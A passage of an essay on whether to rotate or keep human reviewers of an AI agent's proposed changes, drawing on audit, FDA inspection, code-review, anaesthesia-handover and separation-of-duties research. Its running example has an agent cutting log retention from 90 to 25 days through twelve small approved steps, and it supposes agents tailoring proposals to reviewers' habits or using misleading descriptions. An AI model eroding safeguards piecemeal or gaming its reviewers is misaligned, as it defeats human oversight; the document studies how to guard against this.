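When only the lead partner rotates, the new partner still works for the same audit firm, and the client still pays that firm. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues give this kind of rotation as one example of US reforms that did more for the appearance of independence than for the reality. They describe "moral seduction", a gradual build-up of pressures to slant one's conclusions, which most professionals don't notice. Auditors who give in to such pressure typically believe their judgement is sound.

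Moral seduction, like rapport, builds up over time, but it doesn't require anyone to like the client. It can come from fees, colleagues' expectations or a career that depends on keeping the client happy. A new partner doesn't have the old partner's friendships but soon faces the same incentives. Moore and colleagues present this as a testable theory, not an experimental result. It fits the US finding that changing the partner made little difference on average, but so does the simpler explanation that the audits were already sound.

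The client relationship can also outlast a handover when the former auditor later returns. In China, a partner may return to a former client after two years away. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that partners who returned tended to treat their former clients more favourably. A return was also more likely when the client had just faced larger audit adjustments, which suggests that some clients wanted a more lenient partner back.

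This seems to conflict with the FDA data, where investigators who came back after a colleague's visit did better than newcomers. One difference is that the FDA chooses its investigators and a plant has no obvious way to request a particular investigator, whereas an audit firm wants to keep a paying client. A break may restore a reviewer's independent view only if the people under review have no say in who comes back.

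### From yearly visits to a queue of changes

Reviews in these fields are much further apart than code reviews. The FDA made 4,767 inspections of 2,244 plants in seven years, or about one per plant every three years and four months. An investigator on a third visit may have known the plant for most of a decade, while a code reviewer can reach an agent's third change in a single morning. The 57% rise after a third visit is therefore not evidence that an organisation should replace reviewers after two changes, and the five-year limit for audit partners is no better guide to how long a reviewer's term should be.

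Inspectors and auditors do other work for months between visits, so whatever weakened the FDA's repeat inspections was not the fatigue of someone answering a fiftieth permission request. The FDA study is therefore more relevant to familiarity that builds up over months, and it leaves open what happens within a busy day.

Plant managers also have reasons to change their behaviour, since relaxing standards saves money and they can remember an investigator and learn which rooms that person tends to skip. An AI agent may keep no memory of who approved its last change, and then it can't relax its standards as a reviewer becomes familiar. But if it keeps notes on earlier reviews, or if its developers train it on which changes people approved, it could start to fit its proposals to a reviewer's habits. An organisation would then have a reason to rotate reviewers even if their attention never declined.

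Moral seduction applies more readily to reviewing AI-proposed changes, because it depends on the reviewer's employer. The agent doesn't pay the reviewer, but the company that runs it does, and that company usually wants changes merged quickly. A new reviewer faces the same pressure, much as a new audit partner depends on the same fee. Winn's result on inspections suggests that having someone outside the team re-examine a sample of approvals would be a partial remedy. The re-examination would have to pose a real risk to the reviewer, as PCAOB inspections do to auditors.

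A fresh look also covers more in an inspection or audit than in a review of an AI-proposed change. An investigator on a first visit can walk through the whole plant, and a new audit partner examines a full year of accounts. Both see the current state of the organisation, including anything that gradually got worse before they arrived. A fresh reviewer of the twelfth cut to the logs sees only the diff. To get the benefit that the FDA data suggest, the organisation would have to ask that reviewer to examine the current system, for example by checking whether 25 days of logs would be enough to investigate a break-in from two months ago.

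## What is lost when a reviewer is replaced

A new reviewer can't judge whether 25 days of logs are enough without knowing how far back the security team's investigations go. The previous reviewer may have known this but probably never thought to pass it on. How much is lost in a handover depends on how much of this knowledge the organisation can write down and how long a newcomer takes to learn the rest.

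### What a continuing reviewer knows

The reasons for earlier choices are the easiest part of a reviewer's knowledge to write down. Suppose the company decided to keep logs for 90 days because 60 days had proved too few in an investigation. Two sentences next to the setting would preserve that reason, but somebody has to write them at the time, because a year later people tend to remember the number and forget where it came from.

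Dependencies between parts of a system are harder to record. A search of the code will find a program that reads the logs to compare this month's sign-ins with last month's, but not an engineer who downloads the logs by hand every quarter for an audit. Reviewers often discover a dependency only when a change breaks it, so any written list is incomplete.

A refused change leaves no trace in the code. Suppose the first reviewer rejected the agent's proposal to stop recording failed sign-ins. GitHub keeps the closed pull request, but a new reviewer reading the settings file has no reason to look for it. If the agent proposes the same change again, it will look like a new idea. A short list of refusals and their reasons would solve this with little effort.

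A continuing reviewer also knows how the agent usually behaves. For example, the agent may normally change one setting at a time, so a change to three stands out. An organisation can count the agent's past faults by type, but a reviewer's sense of what is unusual is hard to put into words. This knowledge goes out of date when the developer replaces the model behind the agent. The experienced reviewer may keep looking for the old model's mistakes, so the organisation loses less than usual by changing reviewers at that point.

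A new reviewer can ask a colleague about code that colleague wrote. If an AI agent wrote the code, the earlier reviewers may be the only people who ever understood the change, and the only other source is the agent whose work the new reviewer is supposed to check.

Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, argue that good review depends on the whole process, from creating a pull request to holding a retrospective afterwards, and that each stage should pass on its context in a form the next can use. They note that reviewers often lack the rationale for a change, and that future changes depend on someone writing down the lessons of past reviews. In their proposal, which they have not tested, AI agents assist at every stage and people keep the key decisions. If it worked, less would be lost when a reviewer is replaced, although an AI-written account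 of past decisions could itself frame them misleadingly.

### Reviewing the same file again

The most detailed figures on how much familiarity helps come from Microsoft and concern human-written code. For *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) asked seven developers to rate 145 review comments on their own changes. The researchers classified another 844 comments themselves and used both sets to train a program to recognise useful comments. The program relied most on whether the author later changed code within a line of the comment, and it misclassified about 17% of comments in tests. The researchers then applied it to about 1.5 million comments from 190,050 reviews in five large projects.

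When people reviewed a file for the first time, 32–37% of their comments were useful, depending on the project. Among people who had reviewed the file before, the share was 65–71%. It rose with the number of earlier reviews until about the fifth, then levelled off between 70% and 80%. Having changed the file before helped less, raising the share by 1 to 11 percentage points, and people who had changed it ten times did no better than those who had changed it once.

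Reviewers from other teams wrote slightly more useful comments than the author's teammates. This suggests that knowing the code matters more than knowing the author. That favours rotation, because an organisation can bring in someone who knows the files but has no ties to the people running the agent.

The gap between first-time and repeat reviewers probably overstates the effect of familiarity. Many Microsoft teams have new developers review code before they may change it, so a lot of first-time reviewers were also new to the job. The measure is also better suited to a code author's purposes than to deciding whether to approve a change. Authors rated a comment as not useful if the reviewer was only asking a question to understand the code, so a newcomer who asks "why do we keep only 31 days of logs?" would usually lower the score, although that question might expose the whole trend. Bosu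 and colleagues also didn't measure how many faults reviewers missed.

The closest evidence for agent-written code is the work on 400 repeat reviewers on GitHub, whose comments changed little in specificity as the reviewers gained experience. This finding shows no sign of the improvement seen at Microsoft, but a specific comment isn't necessarily useful, and experience with an agent's pull requests is a poor measure of how well someone knows a particular file.

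### The cost of learning

If a newcomer needs k changes to become effective, a reviewer with a term of L changes is fully effective for only (L − k)/L of it. The Microsoft figures suggest a k of about 5. This formula counts the first five reviews as worthless. A milder assumption is that a newcomer starts half as effective as an experienced reviewer and gains a tenth of full effectiveness with each change.

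| Term (changes) | Share of the term at full effectiveness, k = 5 | Average effectiveness if the newcomer starts at half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 60% |
| 6 | 17% | 75% |
| 12 | 58% | 88% |
| 24 | 79% | 94% |

If each reviewer served for three changes, four people would review the twelve cuts to the logs and none would become fully effective. Short terms lose a lot under either assumption, and each handover also loses the running total of evidence.

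Habituation pulls the other way. On the milder assumption, each handover costs the equivalent of 1.5 fully effective reviews (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1). Suppose that effectiveness also falls by a share d of its full level with every change a reviewer has judged. The average loss over a term is then about:

1.5/L + d(L − 1)/2

This is smallest when L = √(3/d). If effectiveness falls by 1% per change (d = 0.01), the best term L is about 17 changes, and if it falls by 0.1%, about 55. Nobody has measured d for code review, so these are not recommendations. But because of the square root, a tenfold error in d changes the best term only about threefold.

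The value of k is also uncertain. A reviewer needs fewer than five readings to understand a one-line log setting, but could read it fifty times without learning how far back the security team's investigations go, which a colleague could explain in one sentence. If a good briefing halved the learning burden, the best term in the 1% case would drop from about 17 changes to 12.

### Handovers during surgery

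Anaesthetists often relieve one another during an operation. Cooper and colleagues (1982) reviewed 1,089 reports of preventable errors and failures in anaesthesia. According to the *Summary Table of Intraoperative Handoff Studies* (2013), they found 28 incidents in which an anaesthetist discovered and corrected an error, and 10 in which they linked an error to the relief itself.

Replacing a reviewer can help catch errors or cause them, but the ratio of 28 to 10 doesn't show that it does more good than harm. People may report an error they caught more readily than one they caused. It is also easier to recognise a caught error than to trace a later mistake back to something nobody mentioned at the handover.

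*Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care* (Saager and colleagues, 2014) studied 135,810 patients at the Cleveland Clinic and found that each handover was associated with 8% higher odds of death or a serious complication, after adjusting for the length of the operation, the patient's condition and similar factors. Before adjustment the difference was much larger. Death or a serious complication followed 8.8% of operations without a handover and 21.2% of those with four or more, which makes the odds about 2.8 times as high. Long and difficult operations have more handovers, and the adjustment removed most of the difference. The adjusted estimate implies odds about 1.4 times as high with four handovers (1.08⁴ ≈ 1.36).

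Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes*, pooled eight studies and estimated that the combined risk of death and complications was 44% higher with a handover. An average of 1.44 looks too high, because six of the eight studies in their table have adjusted estimates between 0.89 and 1.12, where 1 means no difference. All but one of the studies they reviewed relied on past records, in which handovers may just have been more common in harder cases.

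The exception is a randomised trial, *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (Meersch and colleagues, 2022), which assigned 1,817 patients at 12 German centres to either a complete handover or none. Within 30 days, 30% of the handover group and 33% of the other group had died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that a handover raises the risk by more than about 2 percentage points. None of the hospitals used a standard handover protocol, so careful procedures can't explain the lack of harm.

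Information still goes missing in handovers. *Improving intraoperative handoffs for ambulatory anesthesia* (Dexter, Osman and Epstein, 2019) describes a study in which the pharmacy's drug records differed from the anaesthetists' own in 5.7% of cases with a single anaesthetist and 12.0% of cases with a handover. It also describes a study of about 141,000 patients in which short breaks, after which the original anaesthetist returned, were associated with slightly better outcomes. The researchers thought this might be because the colleague covering the break, usually an experienced nurse anaesthetist, looked over the patient's care. This resembles the FDA data, in which investigators did better when they returned to a plant after a colleague's visit.

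The trial is the best evidence that replacing a skilled person midway doesn't have to cause harm. But an anaesthetist who takes over can see the patient and the monitors, and can ask the outgoing colleague questions. A code reviewer who has only the diff can do neither. Harm in surgery also usually shows within days, whereas nobody notices missing logs until an investigator needs them.

### When the only expert leaves

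Keeping the same reviewer can also lose knowledge. If one person has reviewed everything, the organisation loses all that knowledge at once when that person leaves. Mirsaeedi and Rigby (2020), in *Mitigating Turnover with Code Review Recommendation*, suggest choosing reviewers partly so that knowledge spreads before anyone leaves. Always choosing the person who knows the files best gives every change an expert reviewer, but it overloads a few people and teaches nobody else. Mirsaeedi and Rigby therefore consider three goals together: expertise in each review, a manageable workload for the core developers, and knowledge spread across the team.

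Sofia, the research group's review bot, ranks candidates by their past contributions, their knowledge of the change, what they would learn from reviewing it and how likely they are to stay. Its developers still think every pull request needs an expert, and suggest adding a "learner" who knows enough to give useful feedback and will learn from the review. *The Cost vs the Benefit of Adding an Extra Code Reviewer* also proposes an extra reviewer, but only for changes to files that the team would struggle with if a particular person left.

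Most of the protection against departures comes from having a second person who understands the file. If each engineer has a 20% chance of leaving within a year, a file that only one understands has a 20% chance of losing its last expert. With two who understand it, the chance is 4%, and with four it is under 0.2%. This assumes that they leave independently, which is not true if the company closes the whole team. An organisation doesn't need to rotate everyone through the log settings to be reasonably safe.

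These methods infer what people know from their activity on files. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2021), which discusses an earlier paper by Rigby and others, questions how accurately file changes capture knowledge but offers no better measure. The problem is worse for agent-written code, because no engineer has learned the file by writing it, and someone who approved fifty changes without much thought would look like an expert.

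### Code owners and review rotas

Code platforms already let teams choose between keeping a reviewer and alternating reviewers. On GitHub, a project can list code owners, the people or teams responsible for particular files. GitHub then requests their review of any change to those files, and the project can require an owner's approval before merging. If one named person owns the log settings, that person is a continuing reviewer until they leave the role.

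If a team receives a review request, GitHub can assign it to a member automatically. Round-robin assignment chooses whoever has gone longest without a request, while load balancing considers each member's recent and outstanding reviews. Both spread the work, but neither considers who reviewed the last change to the same file. A project that names a team as code owner and turns on round-robin assignment therefore alternates reviewers, perhaps without intending to. Large companies may consider more than an even workload. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) considers accuracy, delay and workload in reviewer selection at Meta.

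Round-robin assignment differs from rotation by term because the same people keep coming back. In a team of four, each member would see about three of the twelve cuts to the logs. No one would reach the five reviews at which the Microsoft figures levelled off, and the team would need about twenty changes to the same file before everyone did.

In return, each reviewer sees bigger steps. Suppose the log changes happen to go to the four members in turn. The first member approves 81 days and next reviews the fifth cut, when the agent proposes 53. That is 34% below the 81 days they remember approving, well over the 20% tolerance in the earlier example. A continuing reviewer who treats the latest setting as normal would see only another 10% cut. The advantage depends on the reviewer remembering a number from several weeks ago, and it disappears for slower drift, since four cuts of 3% add up to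 only about 11%.

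## Separation of duties and the two-person rule applied to a sequence of changes

Banks, armies and purchasing departments have long had rules about who may carry out each step of a process. Some require a different person for the next step and others require the same one, so they offer an exact way to describe rotating or keeping a reviewer. However, most of these rules exist to stop one dishonest person from acting alone, and the cuts to the server logs can be approved even when every reviewer is honest.

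### Two keys

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight principles for protecting stored information. One of them, separation of privilege, holds that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. If different people, organisations or programs hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. It also mentions a user who wants a file to change only if two people agree, which is very close to an approval gate.

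Under the two-person rule, an AI agent can propose shortening the log retention period, but a person must approve the change. The period still fell from 90 days to 25 because the agent proposed twelve reductions and the reviewer, who did nothing dishonest, approved each one.

Adding a second human reviewer may help less than it seems to, because one misleading description can persuade both reviewers if, for example, they both read that the change will "trim unused logs to reduce storage costs". The checks by the two reviewers in RobotCorp's safety case are closer to independent, because both first read a safety-relevant change without the agent's explanation.

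Separation of duties extends the two-person rule to tasks with several steps. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, explain it with purchase orders. An employee who can both create and approve orders can easily approve a phony one and pocket the money. If different people must create and approve orders, the fraud needs at least two conspirators, which makes it much more likely that someone will find out.

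Part of the protection is therefore deterrence, which doesn't work on the reviewer of the log settings because that reviewer isn't conspiring with the agent and has no reason to fear discovery. The agent gets the cooperation it needs because each request looks reasonable.

Simon and Zurko trace much of the later work to Clark and Wilson's 1987 policy for commercial computer systems, which divided a process into steps and gave each step to a different person. Clark and Wilson also suggested choosing the people at random, so that would-be conspirators could end up together only by chance.

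Random selection would also limit how much one persuadable pair of reviewers could let through. Suppose two of an organisation's ten reviewers are too easily swayed by arguments about cost. If they always review together, every such argument succeeds. If the organisation draws two of the ten at random for each change, that pair reviews one change in 45 on average. The chance that it reviews at least one of 50 changes is still about 67% (1 − (44/45)⁵⁰), so random selection is weak protection when a single bad approval could cause harm. Random selection would not have helped with the log cuts, because almost any pair would have approved each of them.

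### Rules that take account of earlier approvals

Simon and Zurko list several forms of separation, which differ in whether a person's earlier actions affect what that person may do next. If Ana is one of the reviewers of the log settings, how many of the twelve cuts she could approve depends on which form is used.

| Form of separation | Rule | Cuts that Ana may approve |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Nobody may hold both the proposing and the approving role | 12 |
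| Simple dynamic | A person may hold both roles, but not use them at the same time | 12 |
| Operational | The roles a person holds may not together cover every action in a task | 12 |
| Object-based | Nobody may act on an item that they have acted on before | 1 |
| History-based | Nobody may perform every action in a task on the same item | 11 or 12 |

Only the object-based and history-based forms depend on who acted earlier. Object-based separation amounts to rotating the reviewer after every change. Under the history-based form, how many changes one reviewer can approve depends on what the organisation counts as a task. If each cut is a separate task, Ana can approve all twelve as long as she doesn't propose any of them. If the whole series of approvals is one task, she can approve eleven and somebody else has to approve the remaining one.

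Static separation is particularly weak when reviewers rotate. Suppose Ben gives the agent its tasks in March, then gives up that role and becomes a reviewer in April. A system that checks only current roles finds no conflict, yet Ben can now approve a change he requested in March. An organisation that rotates its reviewers therefore needs to check what each new reviewer did before joining.

Even the most flexible of these rules uses very little history. Simon and Zurko picture that history as a three-dimensional table of people, actions and items, in which each cell records whether that person has performed that action on that item. The cell for Ana approving the log settings changes from "no" to "yes" after the first cut and is still "yes" after the twelfth. The table is enough to decide whether Ana may approve again, but it doesn't contain the 90 or the 25.

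### Vouchers and accounts

Ravi Sandhu, a computer scientist, worked out how a computer could enforce separation by keeping such a history with each item. In Sandhu (1988), *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, each item carries a statement of which operations may follow one another, and the statement turns into a record as people carry them out. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, develops the idea with the example of a payment:

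1. A clerk prepares a voucher, a form that requests the payment.
2. A supervisor approves it.
3. A clerk issues the cheque, but not the clerk who prepared the voucher.

As each person acts, the system replaces the role in the statement with a name. If Tom prepared the voucher and then tries to issue the cheque, the system blocks him. Tom may still issue cheques for vouchers that other clerks prepared.

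The voucher is finished after a few steps, but the account that pays the cheque may last for decades. Sandhu points out that an account can have hundreds of debits and credits while the organisation employs only a few dozen clerks. Requiring a different person for each one would, he writes, "paralyze the organization". He therefore enforces separation mainly on vouchers, and lets accounts change only through operations on vouchers. The system records who opened an account so that somebody else has to close it, but it keeps no list of who made each debit.

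A pull request is like a voucher, and the log setting is like an account. Under Sandhu's scheme, the system would ensure that different parties proposed and approved each of the twelve cuts, but the setting's own history would include none of them. Decomposition takes place at the level of the setting, where the scheme leaves this gap. The gap matters little in accounting, because people also check account balances. The equivalent for the logs is for someone to check the retention period itself from time to time, regardless of the approvals on individual changes.

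Another of Sandhu's rules bars a supervisor who opened an account from approving cheques drawn on it. In a bank, this removes an obvious conflict of interest. Copying the rule for the logs would do harm, because it would stop the engineer who originally chose 90 days from approving any reduction, and that engineer is the most likely to remember why the company needs 90 days.

Sandhu warns that people will find ways around a rule that keeps them from doing their jobs, so he allows some flexibility. Suppose a supervisor prepares a voucher while the clerks are at lunch and then finds that no other supervisor is available to approve it. Sandhu would let a clerk take over responsibility for the preparation, without redoing it, so that the supervisor can approve the voucher. This keeps payments moving, but the record then names a clerk who didn't do the work. A busy team could satisfy a review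 rota in the same way. If the scheduled reviewer signed off on a change that a colleague had read, the records would show a rotation that never happened.

### Who counts as the second person

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to reduce storage costs, the agent proposes storing fewer logs, and the same engineer approves the change. This appears to satisfy a rule against authors approving their own changes, because the agent is the author. But only one human took part, and that person wanted the saving. To preserve the rule's purpose, the organisation has to treat whoever assigned the task as an author too.

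Sandhu considered a similar problem when programs began to make decisions that clerks and supervisors had made. He wanted separate programs to prepare, approve and issue a payment, and a rule that no single programmer could modify all three. He disagreed with people who argued that one program could do all three steps, provided that its programmer didn't also operate it.

His argument applies the separation to the people who can change how the steps work, rather than to those who carry them out. An agent that maintains a company's servers may well have access to the tool that lists past log settings for reviewers. If it can propose changes to both the servers and the tool, the same reviewer shouldn't approve both, and ideally a different proposer should maintain the tool.

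### Binding of duty

Some processes need the opposite rule. *On the Satisfiability of Constraints in Workflow Systems* (Crampton, 2004) describes binding of duty, which requires whoever performed one task to also perform another. For example, the employee who took a customer's first complaint call also handles the follow-up because they already know the case. Binding can also limit how many people see sensitive information.

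Crampton writes separation-of-duties and binding-of-duty rules in one form, (D, (t, t′), ρ). If someone in the group D performs task t, then that person and whoever performs task t′ must stand in the relation ρ. For separation of duties, ρ is "≠" and the two people must be different. For binding of duty, ρ is "=" and the same person must perform both tasks.

In this notation, let uᵢ be the reviewer of the i-th cut. Continuity requires uᵢ = uᵢ₊₁ from the first cut to the twelfth. Rotation after every cut requires uᵢ ≠ uⱼ for any two different cuts i and j. Rotation every three cuts uses both rules, binding each reviewer to three successive cuts and requiring a different one after each handover. In practice, an organisation that rotates reviewers is mostly deciding how many successive cuts each reviewer should keep.

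Crampton also mentions rules that two tasks must go to different people in the same department, or that the later task must go to someone more senior. A successor from the same department could probably find out how far back security investigations go by asking a colleague. A more senior successor might find it easier to question the nine cuts that colleagues have already approved. Both ideas are plausible for code review, but Crampton explains how to express such rules and doesn't test whether they make anyone more careful.

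Karapetyan and Gutin (2021), in *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers*, combine separation and binding in a purchasing process with six steps:

- creating the order
- approving it
- signing for the goods
- countersigning
- creating the payment
- approving the payment

Four rules require different people for certain pairs of steps, such as signing and countersigning. One binding rule requires the same person to create the order and sign for the goods.

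These five rules alone require only two people. Karapetyan and Gutin also specify which steps each of eight employees may perform, and this raises the minimum to three. Two employees may create orders and two may sign for goods, but only one may do both. If that person is away, the company can't complete any orders, even with the other seven at work. Binding a reviewer to the log settings carries the same risk.

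### Assigning reviewers to the twelve cuts

Suppose six engineers know the servers well enough to review the log settings. One gave the agent its task and so is ineligible, which leaves five. The number of reviewers the organisation needs depends on the rules it adopts.

| Rules for the twelve cuts | Fewest reviewers needed | Possible with five? |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per cut, nobody reviews more than three in a row | 2 | Yes |
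| As above, and nobody returns after a handover | 4 | Yes |
| As above, with two reviewers per cut | 8 | No |
| One reviewer per cut, at most three in a row, no returns, and the reviewer of the first cut also decides the twelfth | No number is enough | No |

The third arrangement fails when it runs out of eligible reviewers. Two reviewers handle the first three cuts and two others the next three, which leaves only one eligible reviewer for the seventh. The sequence stops with 48 days of logs left, though not because anyone has noticed the trend, and the organisation will probably grant an exception and continue.

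In the last arrangement the rules contradict each other. An organisation might want the first reviewer back for the final decision, so that someone who remembers the 90 days takes part, but it has also forbidden anyone to return. Hiring more engineers can't solve this. If the organisation drops the ban on returns, the contradiction disappears and two reviewers are enough again.

Crampton distinguishes three kinds of failure. The rules may conflict regardless of who works at the organisation, the organisation may lack people authorised to do the steps, or a process that was possible at the start may become impossible because of who has already acted. An organisation can check for conflicting rules before the agent proposes anything. To avoid the third failure, it also has to check, each time it assigns a reviewer, that the remaining steps can still be completed.

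Staff absences further reduce the margin. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) uses "resiliency" for whether people can still complete a process under its rules when some of them are absent. Rotation with single reviewers and no returns needs four of the five engineers. If each independently has a 20% chance of being unavailable throughout, at least two are missing about 26% of the time, and the rota fails.

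Suppose the organisation wants at most three people to review the twelve cuts, so that each gets to know the settings, and still lets nobody review more than three cuts in a row. The twelve cuts then need at least four terms, so at least one of the three people has to serve twice. An organisation that wants both short terms and a small, knowledgeable group has to let reviewers return. The FDA investigators' better results after a colleague's visit give some reason to think this could work.

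When no assignment satisfies every rule, the organisation has to decide which one to break. *The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* (2015) suggests giving each violation a penalty and looking for the plan with the lowest total. In its example, breaking a binding rule carries a smaller penalty than breaking a separation rule. That makes sense for payments, where letting clerks approve their own vouchers is more dangerous than bringing in a new clerk. When a setting changes gradually, the order may be reversed, because replacing the only reviewer who remembers that it started at 90 days could do more harm than letting that person review a fourth change. If every reviewer can see the original setting, the penalty for breaking the binding rule can be low again.

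No known method quickly finds a valid assignment in every large case. Karapetyan and Gutin note that real processes usually have few steps and many possible users, which makes the problem manageable. An agent's changes reverse these proportions, since there may be hundreds of changes and only a handful of reviewers. Someone can still work out a rota with fixed terms on paper, and only elaborate combinations of rules would need special software.

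The rules for separation and binding also ignore what each step changes. To check them, Karapetyan and Gutin need only a pattern, which is a division of the steps into groups performed by the same person. Three steps have five possible patterns, and twelve have about 4.2 million. Keeping one reviewer for all twelve log cuts is one pattern, and having four reviewers take three consecutive cuts each is another. The patterns are the same whether the agent cuts the logs to 25 days or leaves them at 90, so the choice of pattern cannot by itself reveal the total cut.

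### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

*Iterative Plan Construction for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2013) uses the "two-man" rule as another name for separation of duties. But the US two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires more than a second person.

The two-person rule is meant to ensure that a lone individual can't perform an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon, according to a 2013 U.S. Air Force instruction that has since been replaced by *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020). U.S. Air Force safety rules require at least two authorised people during any operation with a nuclear weapon, apart from specific exceptions. These people must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task and must understand the relevant safety and security requirements. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive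 Operations* likewise requires each person to have technical knowledge and to be "in a position to detect incorrect or unauthorized operations".

Under the two-person rule, each person has to know what a wrong act looks like and be able to notice one. A guard who watches a technician but doesn't understand the work can't serve as the second person, and neither can an expert who can't see it.

Suppose two engineers review the twelfth cut, from 28 days of logs to 25, and both have only the diff. They know what the setting does and would catch a typing error that left 2 days instead of 25. They meet the nuclear standard if the operation is the cut from 28 days to 25, because they can see all of it and are entitled to approve it. They don't meet it if the operation is the whole reduction from 90 days to 25, which nobody has authorised and neither engineer can detect from the diff. Every change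 in a sequence can therefore satisfy the two-person rule even when the sequence as a whole does not.

The second engineer does help, because two people may notice different things about a change. In the statistical model of reviewers, two people who pooled independent impressions of a single change would have about 0.7 standard deviations of evidence, compared with 2 for one person who correctly added up the evidence from all sixteen changes.

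Nuclear crews also work to certified procedures, so the second person knows the correct next step before the first person takes it. Code reviewers usually have no such procedure to check what the log setting should be after the twelfth change. The nearest equivalent is a fixed baseline of 90 days, which would let both engineers see that 25 days departs from what the company had approved.

### Two reviewers with the same history

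An organisation could instead keep the same two reviewers for all twelve cuts. They would have the experience that the nuclear rules call for, and together they should remember more than one reviewer would. But they would have read the same descriptions in the same order and approved the same earlier settings. If both compare each cut only with the current setting, neither will object to any of the twelve, and adding more reviewers who make the same comparison wouldn't change that.

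A long partnership could weaken the check in other ways. Each reviewer may read less carefully, trusting the other to read closely, and refusing a change means disagreeing with a colleague as well as with the agent. A pair that gets on well may settle doubts in a brief conversation, which leaves no record for a successor. These risks justify caution about permanent pairs, though none of the nuclear rules was written for a long series of small software changes.

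Rotating the pair solves part of this, but it increases the number of people who can approve changes. Under the rules in the table, having two reviewers per cut with terms of three requires eight people instead of two. The Air Force safety rules instead keep the number of people who perform nuclear weapon operations to the minimum the work requires. Each additional reviewer is another person someone could persuade or pressure. An organisation can limit this risk by withdrawing each reviewer's right to approve when their term ends.

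An older banking system combined frequent rotation with a second signature. Nash and Poland studied this system, a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions. According to Simon and Zurko, it had two separate groups of authorising officers. A manager chose one or two people from each group as officers of the day, and every transaction needed approval from one officer in each group. The manager was not supposed to be one of the officers, although the product's documentation allowed small companies to combine the roles.

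This arrangement makes it hard for a dishonest employee to secure approval in advance. It would not hinder the log cuts, because proposals that arrive weeks apart would nearly always go to different pairs, and each pair would see only one modest reduction. A system that is better at keeping conspirators apart also makes it less likely that anyone sees two successive steps.

### Compulsory leave

Banks often require employees in sensitive jobs to take an unbroken period of leave each year, commonly two weeks, while someone else does their work. This is meant to expose fraud that an employee has to keep hiding. For example, an employee who steals one customer's payment may cover the gap with a second customer's payment, then cover that gap with a third's. When the employee is away, the covering stops and complaints reach a colleague who has no reason to hide them, so the fraud can come to light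 even if the colleague suspects nothing.

Sending the reviewer of the log settings on leave would expose little, because the reviewer isn't hiding anything. Pausing the agent is closer to the bank's rule, and could reveal a fault that the agent had been correcting every night before anyone noticed. But a shortened log needs no such upkeep, since the retention period stays at 25 days whether or not the agent is running. And if another copy of the same model takes over during the pause, it may continue whatever the first copy was doing.

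The agent proposes its log cuts some weeks apart, so a reviewer's two-week absence could also fall between two of them. The stand-in would then approve other changes and never look at the log settings.

However, the bank's stand-in answers the telephone as well as handling the queue of approvals, and so hears customers' complaints. Similarly, a stand-in reviewer who received the security team's questions as well as the agent's proposals might hear from an investigator that the entries from two months ago are missing. That would reveal the combined effect of the changes, even if the agent proposed nothing during those two weeks.

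## Arrangements that combine fresh and continuing reviewers

A bank's stand-in looks at the work with fresh eyes for two weeks before the regular employee returns. An organisation can similarly combine fresh and continuing reviewers of an agent's changes by letting reviewers' terms overlap, or by keeping one reviewer and bringing in others for particular tasks, such as comparing the current system with a much earlier version.

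### Staggered pairs

Suppose two people review every change to the log settings. Each serves a term of six changes, and a new term starts every three changes, so one reviewer is halfway through when the other arrives. After each term, a reviewer sits out the next six changes, so four people can keep the rota going indefinitely. The last column shows what happens to the logs if the agent cuts retention by 3% with each change.

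| Changes | Halfway through a term | New arrival | Log retention afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Emil (half a term, to start the rota) | Ana | 82 days |
| 4–6 | Ana | Carl | 75 days |
| 7–9 | Carl | Dina | 68 days |
| 10–12 | Dina | Emil | 62 days |
| 13–15 | Emil | Ana | 57 days |

From the fourth change on, one of the two reviewers has always judged at least three earlier changes. Both see the diff, and both have to approve it. If they disagree, someone outside the pair should decide, because a newcomer may give in to a more experienced colleague.

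No reviewer on the rota sees more than six changes in a term. With the same 20% tolerance as before, measured from the start of each term, nobody objects to the 3% cuts. Single reviewers with terms of six changes let through the same drift with half the reviewing effort.

The overlap helps if reviewers use it to talk. When Carl joins at the fourth change, Ana can tell him that retention was 90 days when she started. If he compares later cuts with 90, he will object at the eighth change, when the agent proposes 71 days. But if each reviewer passes on only the value from the start of their own term, the pair can look back over nine changes at most, and steady cuts of less than about 2.4% each will still be approved.

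Returning reviewers may also notice a slower drift. Emil approved 82 days at the third change and comes back at the tenth. If he still remembers the 82 after six changes that he didn't review, he will object at the eleventh, when the agent proposes 64. He is no longer strictly a fresh reviewer, though the FDA data suggest that such returns can work well.

### When two reviewers rely on each other

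Working in pairs can lose its benefit if the reviewers rely on each other. Suppose a reviewer working alone notices 60% of harmful changes. Two equally careful reviewers working independently would together notice 84% (1 − 0.4²). If having a partner makes each notice only 37%, the pair notices about 60%, the same as one reviewer working alone, while the organisation pays for two. Shared blind spots would reduce the benefit further.

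Some evidence suggests that requiring a second approval may add little scrutiny. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer wanted engineers to merge twice as many pull requests with the help of AI. As the load on reviewers grew, the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while reviews with a written comment stayed at about three a month. These reviewers were short of time and didn't work in fixed pairs, so the study doesn't show that having a regular partner makes reviewers less careful.

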